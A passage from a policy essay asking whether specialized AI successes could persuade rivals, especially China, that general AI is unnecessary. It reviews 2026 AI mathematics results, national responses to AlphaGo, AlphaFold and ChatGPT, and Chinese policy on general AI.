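pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős thought that nothing could do substantially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. For a million points that multiplies n by only about 1.2, but the extra factor never stops growing at that fixed rate, and the conjecture ruled that out.

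The model was a general-purpose one that OpenAI was testing on a set of Erdős's problems. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or equipped it to search through proof strategies. The proof depended on algebraic number theory, which geometers had not expected to need. A specialized geometry system would probably have had no number theory to draw on, so the proof is fairly direct evidence that the model's breadth helped.

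In August OpenAI published ten mathematical results from a model called Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within a day, from a generic prompt and without internet access. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

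On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results. Each took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. They count 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed, with 63 percent of the 372 solved in full and another 27 percent solved in special cases. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the notoriously difficult problems known as NP-hard.

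In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge published no human-readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, thinks that this proof, unlike other recent ones, needed the expertise of the person steering the model.

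| Result | Date | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 28 of 42 points | July 2024 | two specialized systems, with problems translated by hand |
| Olympiad, 35 of 42 points | July 2025 | general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI |
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May 2026 | general-purpose OpenAI model, not trained specifically for mathematics |
| Olympiad, perfect scores | July 2026 | models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu |
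| Navier–Stokes breakdown proved | September 2026 | internal OpenAI model |
| Unique Games Conjecture proved | October 2026 | internal OpenAI model |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | November 2026 | Claude, with a mathematician's guidance and the Lean checker |

A demonstrator could object that this is weak evidence of how general models perform in other areas. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point about Astra's ten results, arguing that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice material, while cancer research, military strategy and most real decisions offer neither. The features he identifies in mathematics are much the same ones that made protein folding suitable for AlphaFold. So far, general models have beaten specialized ones most clearly on the kind of problem that specialized systems were supposed to be good at.

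That limits what a rival can infer about generality. A government that wants better diplomats has learned little from work on the Riemann hypothesis about whether general AI would provide them. OpenAI argues that a model able to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but it is a forecast by a company that sells the models. Still, a rival can no longer assume that, wherever a clear score exists, a specialized system will do the job best and a general one will add nothing, because in mathematics that held for about a year.

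### A search with no score

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence mechanism that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes. The agents had to decide what counted as interesting without being told what form the answer would take, whereas entrants in the CASP contest are given a sequence and asked for a structure. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

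Credit for the discovery is disputed. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

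How much the episode shows about generality depends on whose account is right. If the agents chose the direction, a general system did the part of biology that AlphaFold leaves to people. If scientists pointed them to it, the agents did a fast and thorough search that a specialized program might also have managed, and the humans supplied the judgement. Either way, the agents depended on databases that specialists had built over decades.

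### The case for staying narrow

The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* presents the opposing view as two bets. The first is that a thousand different narrow networks will outperform one general AI on a real business or military objective, given equal training data, computation and memory, because the general AI takes longer to train, needs more checking and answers more slowly. The second is that people will therefore prove that AGI is possible and then never bother to use it.

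Cost gives the argument some support. AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of the computation that went into GPT-4, as Aguirre pointed out, and looking up one of its 200 million predictions is now free. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be cheaper than that, though it doesn't need to be to be useful. The price of general models is also less of an obstacle than the essay suggests, because any state that is thinking about AGI can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a new theorem.

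The bet that specialized systems would outperform general ones has gone badly in mathematics, although the contest wasn't run on the essay's terms. Nobody gave DeepMind's specialized Olympiad systems and the following year's Gemini equal computation, and a specialized prover built in 2026 with the best current methods might do very well. But AlphaGeometry 2 already contained a Gemini language model. When a specialized system improves because the general model inside it has improved, its success is no longer a reason to stop work on the general model.

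The best argument for specialized systems is their reliability. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and outsiders could check its accuracy against structures it had not been trained on. OpenAI withdrew three proofs from its October release within days and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics, but they found complete Lean proofs for only 42 percent of the results, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which Torres lists, shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result follows a different argument from the written proof, so checking the Lean proof does not verify the written one.

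Mathematicians got around much of this by combining the two kinds of system. Lean is ordinary software with no intelligence of its own, but it is narrow and dependable, and its checks make an unreliable general model's work worth taking seriously. Experts could not make sense of Alpöge's outline of the Riemann proof, but they took it seriously because of the Lean code. Earlier, in August, Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but produced a new theorem about the zeta function along the way. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians examined that work while Claude and another employee turned it into a Lean proof.

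The essay also claims that narrow systems are safer because a network with frozen weights cannot form memories and so cannot carry out a plan with several stages. This has turned out to be false in general. Today's language models also have frozen weights, yet they work as agents for hours by writing down what they have done and reading it back. AlphaFold is safe simply because it can only predict molecular structures.

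The disputes over credit point to another advantage of narrow tools, which is that researchers can use them privately. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's source code, so a laboratory can run it on its own machines without telling anyone what it is working on. Researchers who discuss an unpublished idea with a company's general model have to trust that company, and Axios calls this a core question for science done with AI. A state that does not want to depend on American servers should care about privacy even more, but its natural response is to build its own general model, which is what the demonstrator wants to prevent.

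### Substitutes or complements

The essay compares a thousand narrow networks with one general AI. But a state with general AI would keep its thousand networks, and the general system could use them. The AlphaFold database already takes requests from software as well as people, so an agent that needs a protein's shape can look it up and has little reason to work it out itself. A general model that was very bad at protein folding would therefore lose almost nothing.

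For protein structures, then, the two look like complements. Hill and Stein's result is the most telling here, because laboratory experiments are a far closer rival to AlphaFold than general AI is. AlphaFold provides the same product as the experimenters, a protein's shape, at almost no cost. If that did not reduce the demand for experiments over three and a half years, there is not much reason to expect it to reduce the demand for a machine that does a thousand other things. (Grants and careers change slowly, and the effect on experiments could still appear.)

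In mathematics, specialized and general AI are closer to substitutes, but general models are replacing specialized ones. A state that could have bought a specialized theorem prover in 2024 had a general-purpose model that did the same work better a year later. This weakens the case that specialized AI makes general AI unnecessary. It also shortens the time a demonstration stays persuasive, since the demonstrator has to expect that the rival will soon see a general-purpose model do something similar, possibly one built by the rival's own companies, as with the Olympiad scores from Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

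Tegmark and Aguirre can use some of this evidence better than a strict defender of narrow AI can, because none of the models that produced these proofs is AGI by Aguirre's definition. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which resembles the "oracle" that Aguirre would allow with great care, and Alpöge worked with Claude as a scientist works with an instrument. A demonstrator could point to the proofs and say that people can have this much without AGI. But each success came from a more capable general-purpose model than the last, so a rival impressed by the Riemann hypothesis result has an obvious reason to want the next model.

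## How governments and firms reacted to AlphaGo, AlphaFold and ChatGPT

Governments and companies have already responded to several striking AI systems built by others. Three of the most famous cases are AlphaGo's victory at Go in March 2016, AlphaFold's protein predictions at the end of 2020 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AlphaGo and AlphaFold were specialized and ChatGPT was general-purpose, so comparing what rivals did next gives a rough idea of whether a specialized success satisfies the demand for general AI or increases it.

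Go is a board game with about 10^170 possible positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on games between human experts and then had it play hundreds of thousands of games against itself. In Seoul it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected a program to do so. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the audience at more than 200 million. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it fits Aguirre's definition of a narrow superhuman system.

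### South Korea's two-day response

Two days after AlphaGo's match ended, South Korean President Park Geun-hye held a hastily arranged meeting and called AlphaGo a wake-up call, and her government said it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, by 2020, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. Park thought the country was lucky, saying in a remark reprinted by Gizmodo Australia that thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", "we have learned the importance of AI before ...". The shock extended beyond the government. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes the Go correspondent of a Seoul newspaper on the mood after a defeat: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol."

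A trillion-won programme takes longer than two days to design, however, and Gizmodo Australia noted that the research institute due to receive some of the money was reportedly already being planned. The match probably determined when the government announced the programme and how much it publicised it. Whether the match also increased the sum depends on what officials had budgeted beforehand.

Park spoke of information technology, new industries and jobs. She did not ask whether South Korea needed general AI or only specialized AI, and the money went to AI as a field. In May 2018 the science ministry announced a further 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure, hoping to catch up with neighbouring countries and depend less on foreign technology, as OpenGov Asia reported.

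South Korea's ambitions have since become much more general. In September 2026 the science ministry planned to put 4.7 trillion won into a homegrown model (The Korea Herald, *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model*, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung included that sum in his 2027 budget and called the model a national strategic asset (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). The sum is nearly five times what Park promised for the whole period to 2020. Little of this change is due to AlphaGo, since ChatGPT and much else came in between. A commentator in The Asia Business Daily complained in December 2025 that South Korea had failed to make full use of the "Lee Sedol effect". But Koreans still see the match as the moment when they should have started racing to develop AI, and they now want to compete in general-purpose models.

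### China and the Sputnik comparison

On 20 July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

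Many accounts describe AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite launch of October 1957 that surprised the United States and set off a burst of research spending that eventually put people on the Moon. CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) applied the comparison to AlphaGo two weeks after China released its 2017 AI development plan. The label has better support than most because two professors who advised on the plan used it themselves. They said AlphaGo's success made officials reconsider China's AI strategy immediately, according to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), which calls the match "one turning point".

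Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, did much to popularize this reading, but he applies it to a different match. In his book *AI Superpowers*, extracted by the Canadian broadcaster TVO, the Sputnik moment comes in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's 19-year-old champion. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage, which suggests that the prospect of a defeat embarrassed them.

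The dates don't fit Lee's version. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, wrote in The Diplomat's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that the central authorities had approved the drafting of the plan by July 2016, ten months before Ke Jie's match. The plan was nearly finished when he lost, so his defeat can have affected little more than its reception. The Seoul match came four months before the approval, and Kania concludes that it catalysed the decision "in part". She adds that the cultural importance of Go may explain why Chinese leaders paid the match so much attention.

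Ding objects that the plan continued work already under way. Government agencies published a robotics plan in April 2016 and a three-year AI programme in May, both probably too soon after the Seoul match to have been a response to it. In 2015 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project, and Kania thinks the original push for a national strategy may well have come from companies like his. The plan's drafters also built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The Obama administration published its own AI plans during 2016, which gave Beijing a separate reason to worry about falling behind.

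The plan's opening pages are consistent with Ding's view. They justify the effort by competition between states, the need for a new source of economic growth, an ageing population and the maintenance of social stability, and do not mention Go. The omission proves little, because official documents seldom admit to alarm. Better evidence is a list of fifteen research "megaprojects" that the government drew up in the summer of 2016, after the match. AI was not a separate project on the list until officials added it in February 2017, by Ding's account. Kania dates the announcement to May. AlphaGo most likely raised the priority of AI, which was already on the government's agenda.

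What the plan funded matters more to the argument about general AI than what prompted it. Heide finds in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. The government assigned its leading companies specific applications: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. This could encourage someone who wants rivals to prefer specialized tools, because China's official priority was mostly specialized AI for almost six years after a specialized system made a great impression.

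When China published its AI plan in 2017, nobody had a general-purpose model worth copying, so China was not turning one down. Much of the plan also concerned chips, trained researchers and basic theory, which are useful for any kind of AI. By the time Chinese officials wanted general AI, the country had spent years building up what it would need.

Ding notes that Chinese planners used American AI strategy as a reference point for their own, and he thinks it a reasonable hypothesis that the United States can shape China's approach in some respects. This might encourage anyone hoping to use specialized AI to persuade China that general AI is unnecessary, but the planners concluded from AlphaGo that China was behind.

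### The copies of AlphaFold

AlphaFold's rivals were mostly laboratories and companies, and many of them built one of their own. DeepMind presented its results at the CASP contest in December 2020 but did not publish the full method until the following July. In the meantime David Baker's group at the University of Washington worked from what DeepMind had disclosed and produced RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. Both papers appeared on the same day. (Baker later shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and John Jumper, for designing new proteins.)

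Chinese teams built their own versions of AlphaFold. DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, so anyone who wanted to retrain the system had to reconstruct the training code. The Beijing start-up DP Technology did so with Uni-Fold, and Baidu with HelixFold. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024 but did not allow commercial use. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, then developed an open reproduction called Protenix.

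Baidu and ByteDance still pursued general-purpose AI. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and ByteDance built Doubao, which became one of the most popular chatbots in China. Both companies had the skill to make their own versions of AlphaFold and also wanted language models, as one would expect if the two products do different jobs.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, built ESMFold, which predicts protein structures using a language model trained on protein sequences. It skipped AlphaFold's slow search for related proteins, which made it less accurate but much faster. On 1 November 2022 Meta published an atlas of more than 600 million predicted structures, mostly from microbes that scientists know only from their DNA. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. In 2023 Meta laid off the protein team as it moved towards commercial generative AI, and in June 2025 it founded a division called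 Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Former members of the team continued the protein work at a company they founded, EvolutionaryScale, whose model ESM3 designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known one. In late 2025 the company's scientists joined Biohub, a research organization that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, funds with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Meta invested in general AI instead, but an advertising business has little use for protein structures, so its choice is weak evidence of what a government with hospitals to run would do.

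Hassabis argues that general AI is necessary, though as one of AlphaFold's makers he is among the people best placed to argue that AlphaFold makes it unnecessary. In March 2026, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, he called the company's scientific models impressive but "highly specialized". He wrote that to get limitless clean energy, or to cure diseases nobody yet understands, "we need general AI systems that can find underlying structure and connections" between fields. He expects such a system to use AlphaFold whenever it needs a protein's shape, so he sees the two as complements. Hassabis had a general-purpose model to sell, but he would also have gained more prestige than almost anyone if people had come to believe that AlphaFold was enough.

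Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed delayed models and prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He has since concentrated on Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of the AlphaFold work. *허사비스의 AI 신약 기업 아이소모픽 랩스, 7조 원대 투자 유치* (유, 2026) reported in November that Isomorphic had raised more than 7 trillion won, about $5 billion, and planned to begin clinical trials. That sum is more than South Korea plans to spend on its national model. Investors will pay a great deal for specialized AI, but they are also paying for general AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now entered AI biology.

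### ChatGPT

Google, which owned AlphaFold, was among the companies most alarmed by ChatGPT. It rushed out a competing chatbot, Bard, whose launch went badly, and the company lost more than $100 billion in market value. In April 2023 it announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Hassabis. The combined group later built Gemini.

虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI laboratory, attributes Google's late start to DeepMind's earlier choice of method. DeepMind had aimed to build AGI since its founding in 2010, but it chose reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, and Hassabis thought little of language models, which OpenAI pursued. According to the essay, much of the work in Chinese laboratories imitates DeepMind or is a homage to it. Chinese researchers who admired AlphaGo and AlphaFold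 were therefore admiring a company that had always said it wanted to build AGI.

Google's behaviour counts against the proposal. It owned the world's most celebrated specialized system and knew better than any outsider what that system could do, yet within five months of ChatGPT's release it had reorganized its research to compete in general-purpose models. A defender can fairly reply that Google was protecting its search business, and that DeepMind's founders had always wanted AGI and were never likely to be persuaded otherwise. But governments also have armed forces and export industries to protect, and they may react in much the same way.

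At the end of April 2023, China's Politburo, made up of 24 of the most senior officials in the party, state and army, published a summary of one of its meetings. According to Heide, it was the first such summary to promote the development of general AI. The Chinese term it used can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo also called for a supportive environment for innovation and for attention to the risks.

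Beijing's city government, which oversees a city where many of China's strongest AI companies are based, issued two documents in the following weeks. Its main concern in them was computing power, and in one it called the need urgent. The city planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidize computing capacity, apparently with priority for teams building large models. It also planned to use capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. For data, it recruited nine initial partners, planned a trading platform and considered opening more of its own records to developers. It wanted research into more efficient algorithms, the theory of reasoning and of systems that act on their own, and other possible routes to general AI.

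The city also asked independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for the models, required security assessments for any model able to influence public opinion on a large scale, and encouraged work on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what its users intend. Tegmark expects China's rulers to refuse a machine they cannot control. These measures show that officials had control in mind from the beginning, but they evidently thought they could have general AI and still control it.

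The main evidence that ChatGPT was the cause is timing. Heide notes that Chinese interest in companies like OpenAI had been growing steadily, and a Beijing academy had announced a very large language model, Wu Dao 2.0, in 2021. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which gave Chinese officials a separate reason to intervene over computing power.

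The Chinese authorities approved the drafting of the 2017 plan within four months of AlphaGo's Seoul match, and they responded to ChatGPT within five months. By that measure they reacted about equally fast to a specialized system and a general-purpose one, though they asked for different things afterwards. The finished plan came sixteen months after the match, but that is a poor comparison because the five-month response to ChatGPT was only one sentence in a summary.

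### Three cases without a control group

| Demonstration | Kind of system | What rivals did next | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | specialized | South Korea promised 1 trillion won; China wrote a national AI plan | a Korean institute already in preparation; earlier Chinese programmes; American AI plans |
| AlphaFold, December 2020 | specialized | laboratories and companies built their own versions | demand from biologists and drug companies; gaps in what DeepMind released |
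| ChatGPT, November 2022 | general-purpose | Google merged its laboratories; the Politburo promoted general AI; Beijing planned subsidies for computing power | DeepMind's long-standing aim of AGI; American chip controls |

We can't observe what governments would have spent on AI without AlphaGo. The closest comparison is a government with no national pride at stake in Go, such as Canada's. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China did, because it wanted to keep the researchers who had helped make deep learning work. A good part of the spending after AlphaGo would therefore probably have happened anyway, in China as elsewhere.

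AlphaGo, AlphaFold and ChatGPT are a biased sample because they are famous for the reactions they provoked. In 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, taught itself chess within hours and beat the best chess program of the time, but governments reacted far less. A fair sample would include successes like this one, and the average effect of a specialized demonstration would look smaller.

Even so, the evidence leans against the idea that specialized AI can persuade rivals to give up general AI. After AlphaGo, governments funded AI as a whole, including the chips and researchers that general AI also needs. After AlphaFold, companies copied the tool and carried on with general-purpose models. No rival in these episodes lost interest in general AI because a specialized system had impressed it. Rivals did tend to build more of what they had just seen, such as protein predictors after AlphaFold and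 chatbots after ChatGPT. A demonstration can therefore probably influence what rivals build next, but persuading them to give something up is harder.

Tegmark and Aguirre could answer that nobody has yet tried this kind of persuasion. DeepMind and OpenAI both wanted AGI and treated their systems as steps towards it. Hassabis wrote in 2026 that the AlphaGo breakthrough still informed DeepMind's work towards AGI. Nobody told Park or the State Council that a Go program showed how much a country could have without general AI, and a board game would have been weak support for that claim. Tegmark published his essay in October 2024, long after the first copies of AlphaFold had appeared and China had committed to general AI. No demonstration in the three cases came with an argument for restraint, let alone an offer by the demonstrator to hold back too.

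Of the three systems, AlphaFold best supports the strategy of using specialized AI to persuade rivals that general AI is unnecessary. DeepMind released 200 million predicted protein structures for free, and no country saw its champion lose. The rivals who responded were mainly scientists and companies, and they did more biology. A specialized success that threatens nobody may leave rivals' fear of falling behind roughly unchanged, which is a better result for the demonstrator than AlphaGo's. Anyone planning a demonstration would do well to target a disease rather than a human opponent and to share the results.

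Even then, the demonstrator would not control what rivals concluded from the demonstration. Chinese planners on their own saw a Google program's victory as a sign of American strength. A government that admires a specialized tool will also want to know what else its makers are working on, and DeepMind was working on AGI.

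## What China's government and its AI companies want from general AI

Tegmark's plan depends on China more than on any other rival, and "China" here means at least two groups. The founders of its leading AI companies say openly that they want AGI, while officials talk mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. The two groups would probably react differently to a demonstration that specialized systems are enough.

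### One term for two ideas

The term the Politburo promoted in April 2023 was 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". Chinese speakers use the phrase both to translate AGI and to describe general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so a more careful translation can't settle which one an official meant.

The party often explains its announcements afterwards in its own newspapers. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, it did so here a couple of months later with an article in People's Daily. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) reproduces the key passage in Chinese and English. The passage contrasts general AI with specialized AI (专用人工智能), a term that differs from the Chinese for general AI only in its first character. Specialized AI carries out particular tasks with a particular set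 of algorithms. General AI, "also known as strong AI", takes in text, images and speech together and draws on related experience to solve new tasks, much as a person would.

Chan takes this to mean general-purpose AI, and the examples fit a large language model better than a machine that can do every job. But "strong AI" is an old name for something closer to a human mind, so the passage could also mean AGI. Under both readings, the writer distinguished specialized from general AI, as Tegmark's sympathizers would need to do, and told readers to attach importance to general AI.

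People's Daily also said general AI would help in fields where specialized systems do well. Nurmamat, in *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*, reports that a 2023 commentary listed office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology among the areas that would benefit. Someone trying to show that general AI is unnecessary would look first to drug research and weather forecasting for evidence. The commentator may have used the term "general AI" loosely. Chan finds that local governments' documents treat "AI" and "general AI" as almost interchangeable.

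Chinese has a separate term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能. People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (January 2026) is an interview with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The interviewer began by remarking that people talk about general AI with enthusiasm, then turned to superintelligence as a separate matter. A Chinese official could therefore oppose superintelligence and still want general AI.

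President Trump added to the confusion in September 2026, when he began saying "super intelligence" where he had said "AI". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term. An agreement on "super intelligence" between the two governments might now cover anything from a chatbot to a far more capable system.

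### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets the country's priorities up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. General AI comes up once, at the end of a sentence that encourages work on multimodal models, agents, robots and swarms, where the plan says to "explore development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

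AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo meeting of 2023. It reads "exploring" as deliberately cautious because the word implies neither a deadline nor confidence in any one method. The writer Johanna Costigan, also in the DigiChina collection, points out that Premier Li Qiang's work report, which sets priorities for one year, omits general AI. She concludes that officials consider it a later goal and want economic value from other kinds of AI in the meantime.

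The half-sentence on AGI in China's five-year plan may deserve to be taken more seriously. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend in part on carrying out the plan, so its wording tends to attract public money. But the wording is vague enough that a province could probably satisfy it with a research centre and a conference.

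Applications get far more space. The government's "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, health care, education and public administration. According to Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. She describes these targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. In December 2026 the state planning agency put AI's penetration of key industries above 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret, because a factory with one chatbot and a factory that depends on AI throughout might both count.

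Xi Jinping had set this direction in April 2025, when he chaired the Politburo's second study session on AI (the first was in 2018). Xinhua published the official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi told the Politburo to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and to develop chips and basic software that China controls. He wanted scientists to use AI to change how they do research, which is a fair description of what AlphaFold did for biology. The summary contains nothing about general AI.

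In the same speech, Xi said he wanted China to "win superiority" in AI and make breakthroughs in basic AI theory. An official could read that as permission to fund almost any kind of AI research, including general AI.

### Three tests of whether Beijing is racing

Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, offers three reasons for Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI. Chinese policymakers are unsure that today's methods will lead to it. They don't think the first country to reach AGI will take everything. And they regard AI as a powerful general technology like electricity or the internet, which no country "won".

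Yao Shunyu, whom the internet company Tencent had recently hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, gave the second reason at a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026. He argued that once somebody has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars.

Governments can hide their intentions, so Chan also looks at three choices that a government would make differently if it were rushing to build AGI.

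| Test | What a sprint would look like | What Chan saw in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Beijing lets companies buy as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as they can get | Beijing limits purchases to protect Chinese chip makers |
| Computing power | the state takes over companies' data centres and pools them | the state is slowly linking scattered data centres into a national network |
| Open models | companies stop publishing their best models | officials promote open models and companies keep releasing them |

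All three suggested that China was not racing to build general AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) supports the first, reporting that Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington had relaxed its export controls. But Arcesati describes a mix-and-match policy in which companies may use foreign chips for more advanced tasks while Huawei catches up. Training the largest general-purpose models is presumably one of those tasks, so restricting imports overall may not slow general AI much.

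The second test has a similar weakness. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the national network sends work to underused data centres because American export controls have left China short of good chips. A government short of good chips would want to avoid wasting them whatever it was using them for.

The tests measure how much of a hurry a government is in. A government could badly want general AI and still not hurry, if it expected to copy the leader cheaply within a year. Chan gives good evidence against the claim that China has a secret Manhattan Project, but much weaker evidence that Chinese officials would be content without general AI.

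### The Believer and the Skeptic

ChinaTalk had published an anonymous essay on the same dispute a year earlier, written as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer quotes a February 2025 People's Daily article by Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. The Believer also cites the Bank of China, which had just promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years.

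The Skeptic replies that a trillion yuan over five years is about $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on Stargate, their data-centre project. The bank's money would also go to robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. China's industry ministry did fund projects it called general AI, in the same funding round as the metaverse. Those projects were meant to set up data centres with 1,024 chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

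The Believer blames export controls for the small clusters. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them across many small ones. The Skeptic thinks nobody with money believed in AGI strongly enough to combine them.

ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic on government policy, and that seems right for early 2025. The best evidence is the 1,024 chips, because the ministry chose that number itself. The comparison with Stargate is less useful because it shows only that China was spending less than the United States on AI of every kind, not how officials would divide a given sum between general and specialized AI.

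The essay says what would change its verdict, which is a radical concentration of resources together with a new tone in public statements.

### What has changed since then

Policy has moved most on Chan's third test, open models. By early July 2026 Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 17 July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) cautions against reading that line alone, because Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

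On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Models already released openly are exempt, and future open releases can get automatic licences. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet, but installing a copy abroad could need a licence.

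These rules would make it easier to release a very large model to the whole world than to install a private copy for one foreign customer. A government that wanted to hoard general AI would probably not write them that way. But officials chose size as the threshold, and specialized systems almost never need trillions of parameters, so in practice the limit applies to general-purpose models such as Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot. State media had celebrated that model's 2.8 trillion parameters in August, for example in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). The ministries therefore seem to think that the largest general models have strategic value.

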